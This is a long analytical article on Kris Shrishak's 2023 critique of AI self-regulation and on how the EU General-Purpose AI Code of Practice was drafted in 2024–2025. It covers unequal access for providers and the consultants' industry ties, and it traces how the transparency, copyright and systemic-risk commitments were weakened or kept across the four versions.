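# Kris Shrishak and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

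## Shrishak's case against self-regulation and the origin of the Code, 2023–2024

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show they meet the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. The rules are in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The AI Office, the department of the European Commission that enforces this part of the Act, organised the drafting, and 13 independent experts wrote the text between September 2024 and July 2025. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counted 40 measures in the final version, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

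Kris Shrishak is a senior fellow at Enforce, a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and leads the council's work on the AI Act. He previously researched applied cryptography, privacy-enhancing technologies and the security of internet infrastructure at the Technical University of Darmstadt, according to *Dr Kris Shrishak*, a profile by IHREC, the Irish human rights commission. He has since written on regulators' resources. He made his case against letting AI companies regulate themselves in November 2023, before the Code existed.

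### The dispute of November 2023

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 based its duties on an AI system's intended purpose. Software for sorting job applications, for example, counted as high-risk because of how employers would use it. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the proposal left it out. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the omission hard to defend, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of "foundation models", then the common term for general-purpose models. Spain, which then chaired the Council of the EU, the body representing national governments, spent the autumn reworking these duties into a compromise.

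The compromise broke down on 9 November, when Germany, France and Italy turned against any rules for foundation models at a technical meeting of the Council. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, as Tech Policy Press recounted in *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the Parliament, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the law's chances at that moment were 10% or less, in an interview for *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

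The three governments set out their position on 18 November 2023 in a "non-paper", an informal document for negotiators, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued mainly that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the law should regulate uses and not the underlying technology. They also opposed writing "un-tested norms" into the statute and wanted European companies to be able to compete. The IAPP reported that France and Germany argued the proposed rules would hurt domestic companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Tech Policy Press attributed the governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies.

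Instead of statutory duties, the governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Self-regulation ordinarily means that companies write and police their own commitments with no legal duty behind them, so "mandatory" is an odd word for it. The governments meant to require model cards, documents that describe a model's size, intended use, limits, and results on bias and security tests. A governance body could check the cards and receive reports of breaches. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could set up a system of sanctions later, after an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly broke their transparency commitments during an observation period and did not correct the breaches.

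The governments wanted these commitments to cover small developers as well as large ones. They argued that applying the rules only to the large, mostly American providers would make customers trust the exempted firms less, even if it might look like an advantage for European firms. This argument appears in a Reuters report that Euronews carried as *EU AI Act* (2023).

### Shrishak's two articles

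Shrishak replied in two opinion pieces for Euronews, one published just before the non-paper and one just after it. The first, *Not regulating AI should be out of the question* (15 November 2023), is about who is responsible for fixing faults when the law leaves developers out. Small companies that build products on a model from OpenAI, Google or Mistral do not have the datasets and technical information needed to find and fix its faults. Shrishak gave the example of a healthcare provider whose chatbot gives false medical information. The provider may have to fix the chatbot, while the developer keeps the data and information needed to do so. A law that regulates only applications would therefore put the duty on the party least able to fulfil it. Shrishak could cite the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an industry body representing more than 45,000 small and medium-sized firms, which had called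 for a fair distribution of responsibility.

The argument also depends on developers not taking enough care voluntarily, and Shrishak cited Mistral as evidence of this. In September 2023 the company put a text-generating model online that, by its own account, had no moderation mechanism. Within days, people had shown that the model could produce detailed instructions on ethnic cleansing. One release by one company is weak evidence about an industry, but it was awkward for the French government, which was trying to protect Mistral.

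Shrishak also claimed that deregulation would let the existing American companies dominate, the reverse of what Paris and Berlin expected. This claim is less well supported than his others, and much weaker than his case that deregulation would hurt European firms that build on models. He argued that unregulated models would harm Europe because the public would distrust them, business customers would hesitate to buy them, and small firms could not safely build on them. But the American models would have been just as unregulated as Mistral's, and Shrishak did not explain why the American companies would dominate.

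He wanted the law to require developers to assess, document and fix the risks that their systems pose to safety and fundamental rights. He also recommended that the EU give European start-ups computing infrastructure and "sandboxes" in which to test their products, and he praised the French government for partly financing BLOOM, an open-source model.

A week later, in *Regression to self-regulation means the EU AI Act will fail* (22 November 2023), Shrishak challenged the non-paper directly. He asked in what sense a rule is mandatory if nobody enforces it and a breach has no consequences. He also argued that a code penalises companies that follow it, because they spend money on compliance that competitors in the same market can save by ignoring it, and that badly tested systems then reach the public. As evidence that self-regulation had already failed in the technology industry, he cited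 the neglect of data protection in online advertising and the disclosures of Facebook whistleblowers.

He also mentioned the Volkswagen scandal as a case of "innovation" in getting around rules. That example fits his argument less well than he suggested, because Volkswagen was under binding emission limits. It broke them with software that detected laboratory tests, and independent measurements on the road led to its exposure. For AI, the case suggests, if anything, that legal duties need someone outside the company to check the results.

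Shrishak's article does offer grounds for that stronger demand. He complained that the AI Act had relied on self-assessment since the Commission first proposed it, and that the Parliament and the Council had made matters worse by letting companies decide whether their own systems counted as high-risk. He saw the three governments' plan as the latest in a series of such steps and called it "disappointing, but not surprising".

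Shrishak overstated his case when he described the plan as having no sanction for violations, since the governments had ruled out sanctions only for an initial period. This makes little difference in practice, because a sanction would have required repeated breaches, a period of observation and an impact assessment, and would have applied only to transparency commitments. A company deciding how much to spend on testing would have had little reason to worry about it.

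Others also objected to self-regulation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that codes of conduct lack the legal force to compel companies. Like Shrishak, it also pointed to the burden on small firms. Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who led its work on the Act, had already said that "delegating is not the desired scenario", as Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. An unnamed parliament official called the non-paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

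### What the AI Act kept of each side

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The Parliament got duties written into the law itself, and in two tiers, which the three governments had expressly opposed. The deal also provided for codes of practice, which neither the Parliament nor the Council had included in its version of the Act. The idea probably came from the non-paper, but the negotiations were private and there is no public record of who introduced it.

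Article 53 applies to every company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. Such a provider must keep technical documentation on the model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

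The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, including risks to health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 55 also requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate the systemic risks and run evaluations, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and document and report serious incidents, as the European AI Office (2024) explained in a background paper.

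These articles leave many details open, such as how much testing is enough, and Article 56 provides for a code to fill them in. EU product law usually does this through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Industry experts do most of the writing, with a smaller share for civil society and trade unions, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A company that follows a published standard is legally presumed to comply. The Code has a weaker effect. A signatory may use it to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that the signatory falls short.

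The OECD, in *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), classes the Code as a "co-regulatory instrument". In co-regulation, a law sets the duties, and a code or standard drawn up with those affected sets out how to meet them. Unlike under the 2023 proposal, a company that declines to sign still has the same duties, here under Articles 53 and 55, and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and ask for corrective measures. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it takes commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount. If the drafting had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules itself.

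Much of Shrishak's second article therefore does not apply to the Code. At least in law, companies that don't sign the Code must still meet the Act's requirements, and a breach can bring a large fine. The Act does have something similar to the non-paper's initial period without sanctions, since it delayed the power to fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began.

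Shrishak's complaint about self-assessment still holds. Providers test their own models and judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and the Act does not require them to have an outsider confirm the findings before release. The AI Office can evaluate models itself but is not required to.

The Act also covers less than he asked for in his first article. Shrishak wanted developers of general-purpose systems to assess and fix risks, and he named Mistral among them. The Act imposes that duty only in the upper tier. Mistral's model of September 2023, Mistral 7B, had about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model of that size would reach the threshold only after

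10^25 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 240 trillion, many times what developers were using at the time. Mistral also released the model under an open-source licence. A provider that released a similar model under the Act would, unless the Commission designated it, owe a copyright policy and a training summary, and no assessment of the kind of harm that Shrishak described.

Who writes the Code also matters. If the law is general and the companies supply the detail, they decide in practice how much the law requires of them, and co-regulation starts to resemble what the three governments had proposed. Shrishak could not have made this argument about the Code in 2023, but it follows naturally from his distrust of companies that set their own obligations.

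### The first drafting plan, summer 2024

From the start, the Act gave providers a larger role than civil society in drawing up codes. Under Recital 116, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, the AI Office could invite all providers to take part, and could consult civil society organisations "where appropriate".

On 2 July 2024, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the AI Office would have external consultants manage the drafting of the codes of practice (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, 2024). Euractiv's *Inside the EU Commission's rush to build codes of practice* reported that providers would be "in the driver's seat" for codes they could later use to demonstrate their own compliance. *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?*, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles, summarised civil society groups'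 concerns about industry self-regulation and about how little they could see of the AI Office's work. Shrishak is not known to have commented publicly on the plan.

Benifei and other MEPs took up the objection in a letter, which the Italian news agency ANSA reported on 11 July in *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). They had learned that the Commission intended to involve only providers at first, and warned that this risked "enabling them to define concrete practices on their own terms". They asked for civil society and academia to be included from the beginning.

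On 30 July the European AI Office opened the drafting to applicants. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society organisations, rightsholders' organisations, academics and other independent experts to apply by 25 August. The European Commission expected a finished Code by April 2025. A public consultation on transparency, copyright and the handling of risk ran at the same time. ANSA (2024) called the opening a "turning point". The call came less than three weeks after the MEPs' letter was reported, which suggests that the criticism had some effect, although the AI Office may already have planned to widen the process later.

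As in the earlier plan, the Commission hired consultancies to support the drafting. A complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025 alleged that they had conflicts of interest, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Providers also kept a separate channel. On 26 August, an opinion article in Euronews (2024) predicted that they would "still dominate the drafting process" because the AI Office was inviting them to additional workshops. The article urged the AI Office to choose the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting on merit, for their expertise in general-purpose models and their experience of running committees.

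## Who could influence the drafting, September 2024 to July 2025

Under Article 56 of the AI Act, civil society organisations, academics and other companies "may support the process" of drawing up a code, but the Act does not require their participation. The AI Office chose to give providers separate workshops with the chairs, which the Act also does not require.

No public comment by Shrishak on the drafting has been found, and it is unclear whether ICCL took part. ICCL did not sign the protest letter that civil society participants sent to the Commission in April 2025, and it was not among the first signatories of another in July. Its known work on the AI Act in those months dealt with other matters. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), dated 8 November, concerned the independent experts who advise the AI Office. It comes closest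 to the dispute over the Code, because it addressed conflicts of interest and the public transparency of the AI Office's decisions, and campaigners raised both problems about the drafting. On 9 December ICCL (2024) answered a consultation on the Act's definition of AI and its prohibitions. In July 2025 Shrishak urged the Irish government to appoint regulators in *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions*.

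### Three drafts and a final text

The drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An organisation could join only if it was in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of those who lobby the EU institutions. Providers also had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. The participants formed a plenary and could join any or all of its four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, the mitigation of those risks, and providers' internal governance. Thirteen independent experts, whom the AI Office appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of the groups, wrote the text.

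In each round, the chairs issued a draft, the working groups discussed it online, and participants sent in written comments. The providers took part in all this and also met the chairs in a workshop. The chairs then revised the draft. For the first draft, published in November 2024, they could also draw on more than 430 responses to that summer's public consultation.

The European AI Office had planned two weeks for written comments on each draft. Participants got longer for the second, published on 19 December, but the period included Christmas and New Year. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* noted that comments were due by 15 January. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, about a month late. Euronews had reported in February that the experts had asked for more time to incorporate feedback from industry. The working groups met the week after the draft appeared, and final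 comments were due at the end of March.

After March the chairs worked on the final version in private, and the Act's deadline of 2 May passed. On 3 July participants heard about the main changes at an online plenary. One change deleted provisions that would have made providers' safety documents public. The next day a group of organisations asked the Commission to restore the provisions, in a letter published in the European Writers’ Council's *EWC and European Human and Civil Rights Organisations urge Commissioner Virkkunen* (2025). The Commission published the Code on 10 July, a week after the plenary, without another round of drafting.

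### Who met the chairs

Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, published the most detailed account of the process on 30 April 2025, while the chairs were still working on the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. Most of the interviewees it names came from civil society or writers' organisations, so it gives one side's experience. But much of what they described was the format of the meetings, and hundreds of other participants could have contradicted them on that.

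About 350 organisations had no access to the provider workshops. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. European providers such as Mistral were also invited. The AI Office had announced the workshops in advance and promised to make the discussions transparent, for example by giving minutes to everyone in the plenary. According to the investigation's sources, participants never received any minutes. This complaint is more serious than the objection that the workshops took place at all, because a regulator has good reasons to ask companies in private how they test their models, but the other participants needed to know what the companies had said to respond to it.

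Participants had little chance to influence the drafting during working group and plenary meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted on one another's questions. The AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes, although sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, said they could react to speakers only with emojis.

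Voting favours groups that are large or well coordinated. Civil society organisations made up only 11% of participants and industry nearly half, according to the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy. Civil society needed allies to get a question into the top ten, and the AI Office made them hard to find. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of the individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards.

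Time was also short. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, while the large companies had entire policy teams. Civil society had long asked for its own workshop and got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

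Google complained of the opposite imbalance, telling the Commission in a January 2025 meeting that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry lobby paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", though the AI Office had appointed independent experts to lead them.

Google was right by head count. If 15 companies were nearly half of those invited to the workshops, there were a little over 30 providers, fewer than one in ten of the organisations taking part. But head count is a poor measure of access, because only those 30 or so could speak to the chairs in the workshops. The figure for industry as a whole can also mislead. It presumably includes companies that build products on other firms' models, and those companies had reason to want strict duties for model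 developers, as Shrishak pointed out in 2023.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that later signed the July letter, told the investigators that the format "could be seen as a compromise". The AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given the providers direct access. His description seems fair for the original plan, and the process was more open than the writing of harmonised standards. But the compromise depended on the minutes and on a civil society workshop early enough to influence the drafting.

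According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some civil society groups alleged that companies had privileged access, while others praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technicality a barrier. In March 2025, the Commission described the drafting as inclusive and transparent. It did not answer the investigators' questions before they published.

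### The consultants

The investigation also covered the consultants who supported the AI Office, which were the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, although an earlier press report had said that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code. Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

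These ties gave the consultants a reason to stay on good terms with companies the Code would affect. It is less certain whether the ties legally amount to a conflict of interest. EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could impair its independence, and the Commission had asked the bidders to declare any conflict. Their answers are not public. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that business ties do not automatically create a conflict and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring. He thought the arrangement was "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view.

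Insiders said that the consultants managed relations with participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised the written comments. With some 1,000 participants and only 13 chairs, a summary could determine which objections the chairs noticed. Nobody has produced an example of the consultants suppressing a question or distorting a comment.

When the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025, the Commission had still not responded to their criticism, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). No decision by the Ombudsman has been found.

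In ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024), Shrishak had argued that AI experts who help with enforcement should have no conflict of interest with the regulated companies. The consultants would have had trouble meeting that standard, although Shrishak was writing about Irish regulators and the consultants had no part in enforcement.

### From access to influence

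There is strong evidence that providers had better access, but weaker evidence that this access changed the text, partly because little is known about what happened in the workshops.

Corporate Europe Observatory's best example concerns discrimination. In papers sent to national governments, Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move from the risks that providers must assess to the optional ones. The change appeared in the third draft. The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, and the timing fits the claim that they "got their way". But if the papers had an effect, it may have come through the member states, which had their own meetings with the chairs, rather than through the provider workshops.

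The chairs also gave their own reason in a note explaining the third draft, writing that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting an approach that many companies already used. The April protest letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), quoted this passage and objected that almost none of the companies' frameworks dealt meaningfully with human rights. Defenders of the draft also argued that, under the Act, systemic risks must arise from a model's most advanced capabilities. The letter's signatories rejected this reading, as did several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act. The chairs could have held either view without any lobbying, but building on companies' existing practice gives those companies influence even if they did not ask for it.

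Two reports describe private contacts in the last months of drafting. On 30 June 2025, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote in Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had gained privileged access late in the process. They accused the companies of pressing the Commission to put their interests above the views of 1,000 stakeholders. This was an opinion article, but Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at MLex, gave some support to its account of separate dealings. In Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, he said that the Commission had used private meetings with providers to propose a grace period for companies that signed the Code, and had admitted this only after press reports. The grace period concerned enforcement, not the wording of the Code, but it shows that providers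 could discuss matters important to them in meetings that the other participants knew nothing about.

Reactions to the final text suggest that industry gained some, but not all, of what it wanted. The MEP Brando Benifei said that providers "obtained important concessions", as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began", and thanked the Commission for the chance to comment. On the day of publication, CCIA Europe, the technology industry's association, complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the Code still imposed "a disproportionate burden".

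Providers also had power outside the meetings, because the Code was voluntary and the Commission needed them to sign it. Early in 2025 Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". The April letter warned that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Equal speaking time in meetings would not have removed this pressure. The Commission could have responded to a boycott by imposing common rules, but it would have had to write them quickly, since the providers' duties began on 2 August.

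The American government also put pressure on the Commission. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. News of the letter broke at the end of April, so the letter probably does not explain the changes in the third draft, but it may have affected the final text.

Civil society organisations could also threaten to leave, but the Code did not depend on their signatures. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, had walked out by the end of April after raising concerns about deepfakes and propaganda. The drafting continued without it. Others stayed despite misgivings. One representative told the investigators that taking part let the AI Office "rubber stamp" the result, but feared that the minimum requirements would fall further without civil society there.

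## How the commitments changed from the first draft to the final text

The chairs weakened some of the Code's minimum requirements between November 2024 and July 2025. They shortened the list of risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess, dropped the checks on datasets collected by other companies, and limited what the public can read about a model's safety. Other decisions went against the providers. The chairs kept a rule on outside evaluators that providers opposed, and the final copyright chapter relies less on "reasonable efforts" than the drafts did.

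Shrishak is not known to have commented on the wording of any draft or of the final Code, but some of his 2023 arguments are relevant to particular clauses.

### What providers must document and publish

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included a table that described, mostly in general terms, the information providers would have to record about each model. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published a month later, was far more specific. It would have required providers to name the organisations that managed the people labelling their training data, and to give the number and location of those workers. Providers would also have had to break the data down by source and report the location, energy mix and estimated emissions of the hardware.

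*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) dropped all of these details and replaced the table with a form that recommended answers of 20 to 300 words. The form still asked for the energy used in training, and for any methods of dealing with illegal content, personal data and bias in the training data. It no longer asked about methods of dealing with copyrighted material.

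Under the second draft, providers would have described all their tests and the results to regulators, but the form covered evaluation results only for systemic-risk models, although Article 53 of the Act includes testing and evaluation in the documentation for ordinary models too.

Companies that build products on a model were to receive part of its documentation. In Shrishak's example from 2023, a healthcare company has to correct a chatbot that gives false medical information. Under the first two drafts, that company would have received a general description of the training data, but only regulators would have received the test results and the methods of dealing with bias. The third draft added a duty to give such companies any further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The wording, which follows the Act, is open-ended, so a small customer may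 have to argue with a large supplier about what it covers.

The first two drafts let national authorities request the documentation, as Article 53 provides. The third draft made them go through the AI Office, which would have to state a legal basis and purpose and ask only for what was "strictly necessary".

No version of the Code gave the public a right to see the documentation. All three drafts and the final text only encouraged providers to consider publishing it. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, was therefore mistaken to welcome "publicly accessible documentation" of model architecture and design choices. The Act requires providers to publish only a summary of the training content.

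A provider of a systemic-risk model has to write a report on each model and a framework explaining how it manages risks. The chairs' first draft required providers to publish both. They could redact material if disclosing it would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society.

Providers objected that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The chairs recorded this complaint in the second draft and wrote that they had responded by allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information, though the first draft had already allowed this in almost the same words. The actual concession was to let providers publish a model card instead, which companies typically did already.

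The third draft went further and required publication only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also noted this change. The final text kept the condition and required only summaries. A provider that considers publication unnecessary can publish nothing at first, and outsiders will find it hard to dispute that judgement without the documents.

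The companies had a good argument against having to publish safety reports, because Articles 53 and 55 require providers to inform the AI Office and their business customers, but not to publish such reports. Lawyers raised the same objection more broadly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) noted that the first draft introduced obligations not included in the Act, and Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) argued that the forthcoming Code threatened to undermine the Act. A voluntary code can reasonably contain more detail than the law behind it, but this one was meant to show how to comply with existing duties, which makes new duties harder to justify.

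### Copyright

EU law allows companies to copy publicly available works for text and data mining, including AI training, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. Many websites opt out through robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated crawlers should not visit. All four versions of the Code require providers' crawlers to obey it. For other machine-readable opt-outs, such as a notice attached to a single image, the first two drafts required only "best efforts" to comply.

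The other main copyright commitments changed more:

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract | Reasonable efforts to obtain assurances and check their plausibility, or to examine samples | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No specific check |
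| Pirate websites | Reasonable measures to avoid them | Reasonable measures to avoid "widely known" ones | Reasonable efforts to avoid those recognised by courts or authorities | Avoid those recognised by courts or authorities |
| Infringing output | Reasonable measures | "Best efforts" to prevent overfitting | "Reasonable efforts" to limit memorisation | Appropriate technical safeguards |

Much of the first draft already used the word "reasonable". The clearest change from a firm duty to reasonable efforts concerned lawful access to protected works. Under the first draft, providers would "ensure" that they had such access, while under the second they would make "reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure" it. For the final text, however, the chairs removed thresholds such as "reasonable endeavours" and wrote more prescriptive obligations, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya observed.

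The second draft, though cautiously worded, demanded the most of providers using third-party datasets. A provider that downloaded a public dataset without sufficient assurances about its origin would have had to study the dataset's description and check random samples for copyright problems. The third draft reduced this to a question about robots.txt, and the final text dropped the requirement entirely. Lawyers at William Fry criticised the omission, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. Copyright law still applies to content that others have scraped, as Bristows' *Drafting a copyright policy for the EU AI Act* pointed out. But a provider can now follow the Code without asking how its supplier collected the data, and rightsholders have to discover and pursue any infringement themselves.

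The commitment on infringing output changed in almost every version. The second draft required providers to make best efforts to prevent overfitting, where a model learns its training examples so closely that it may reproduce them. The aim was to stop products built on the model from generating copies "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the third draft instead called for efforts to reduce the risk that a model memorises protected training material so closely that it repeatedly generates infringing copies.

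COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain, had welcomed the focus on memorisation. It reported that the responsible chair reconsidered the wording at the last plenary because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition. The final text requires technical safeguards against infringing output, but no measure aimed at memorisation in the model itself. This requirement is firmer than "reasonable efforts" and leaves providers more choice of method. For example, a company could filter the output and leave the memorised text in the model.

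The chairs responsible for copyright wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that it kept the core of the earlier drafts "in a simplified and clearer form". But Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rightsholders' alliance, complained in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that the chairs had diluted the measures and restricted the ability to submit complaints. It objected most strongly to the rule on pirate websites. It argued that because there are so many of these sites and court cases take so long, AI companies could in effect train on almost any book, film or game.

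The alliance had found a gap in the Code, and the final text did not close it. However, a crawler that copies from an unlisted pirate site may still be breaking copyright law.

Groups other than rightsholders also criticized the third draft. In *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025), the association COMMUNIA also found that the chairs had "toned down" the chapter's ambitions, and objected to a narrower scope for the required copyright policy. Bruegel (2025), an economics think tank in Brussels, accepted that models should not reproduce protected works or train on pirated ones, but considered the draft "still unnecessarily restrictive".

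### Systemic risks and outside evaluators

The first draft listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Providers "may identify" others, such as large-scale privacy infringements.

The first draft already treated privacy as optional. The second draft had a compulsory list, "selected systemic risks", and an optional one, "additional risks for consideration", which included most risks to fundamental rights, among them privacy infringements and surveillance. The third draft moved discrimination off the compulsory list. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, credits the third draft with making risks to fundamental rights optional, but most of them already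 were in the second.

The second draft was also inconsistent about the additional risks. In one passage signatories "commit to considering" them, and in another they "are invited to draw from" them. The draft's list of compulsory risks had five entries, because the chairs had merged the automation of AI research with loss of human oversight. The third draft dropped discrimination, and the final text kept the remaining four: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

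The second draft also proposed numerical targets, such as that at least 80% of the evaluations a provider relied on for the most serious level of risk should be state of the art. The chairs called these figures preliminary and replaced them all with sharper reporting commitments in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Some targets would have been hard to measure, since experts can disagree about which tests are state of the art, but the AI Office lost a simple way to compare providers.

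Providers also resisted outside evaluation. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by the AI Office or other qualified evaluators, without specifying how much was sufficient. According to the chairs, providers said that evaluators were still scarce, that the requirement could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might become a pre-approval system. Other participants wanted mandatory testing.

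In the second draft, the chairs narrowed the requirement. A provider would need outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment. Providers could also reject an assessor's recommendations if they recorded the disagreement in their reports.

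The third draft required outside assessment "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The final version of the chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), also requires independent evaluators to test for each systemic risk unless the model is similarly safe to an accepted reference model or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

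WITNESS regretted the lack of a stronger requirement for third-party evaluation, but credited the Code with requiring regular third-party audits. The criticism is more accurate than the praise, because the exceptions to the rule could cover many models. Even so, the rule partly addresses Shrishak's earlier complaint about self-assessment, and the Act contains no equally explicit requirement.

### Large-scale illegal discrimination in the four versions

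Suppose thousands of employers use recruitment software built on the same model, which tends to rank women below equally qualified men. The model's provider would have had different duties under the first draft of the Code than under the final text.

The first draft would have required the provider to treat "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies" as a systemic risk. The provider would have had to work out how its model could cause such discrimination and how likely that was, test the model, plan safeguards, and define when the risk became intolerable. The phrase "individuals, communities, or societies" matches Recital 110 of the Act, which gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of a systemic risk.

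The second draft kept the duty but redefined the risk as "risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination", where propensities are a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. The draft's example, widespread use in "high-stakes automated decision systems", closely fits the recruitment software. The draft excluded intentional misuse, so the provider would not have had to consider an employer who deliberately told the model to reject women. For unintended bias, the provider would have had to set an unacceptable level of risk, run state-of-the-art evaluations, and compare the risk with and without safeguards.

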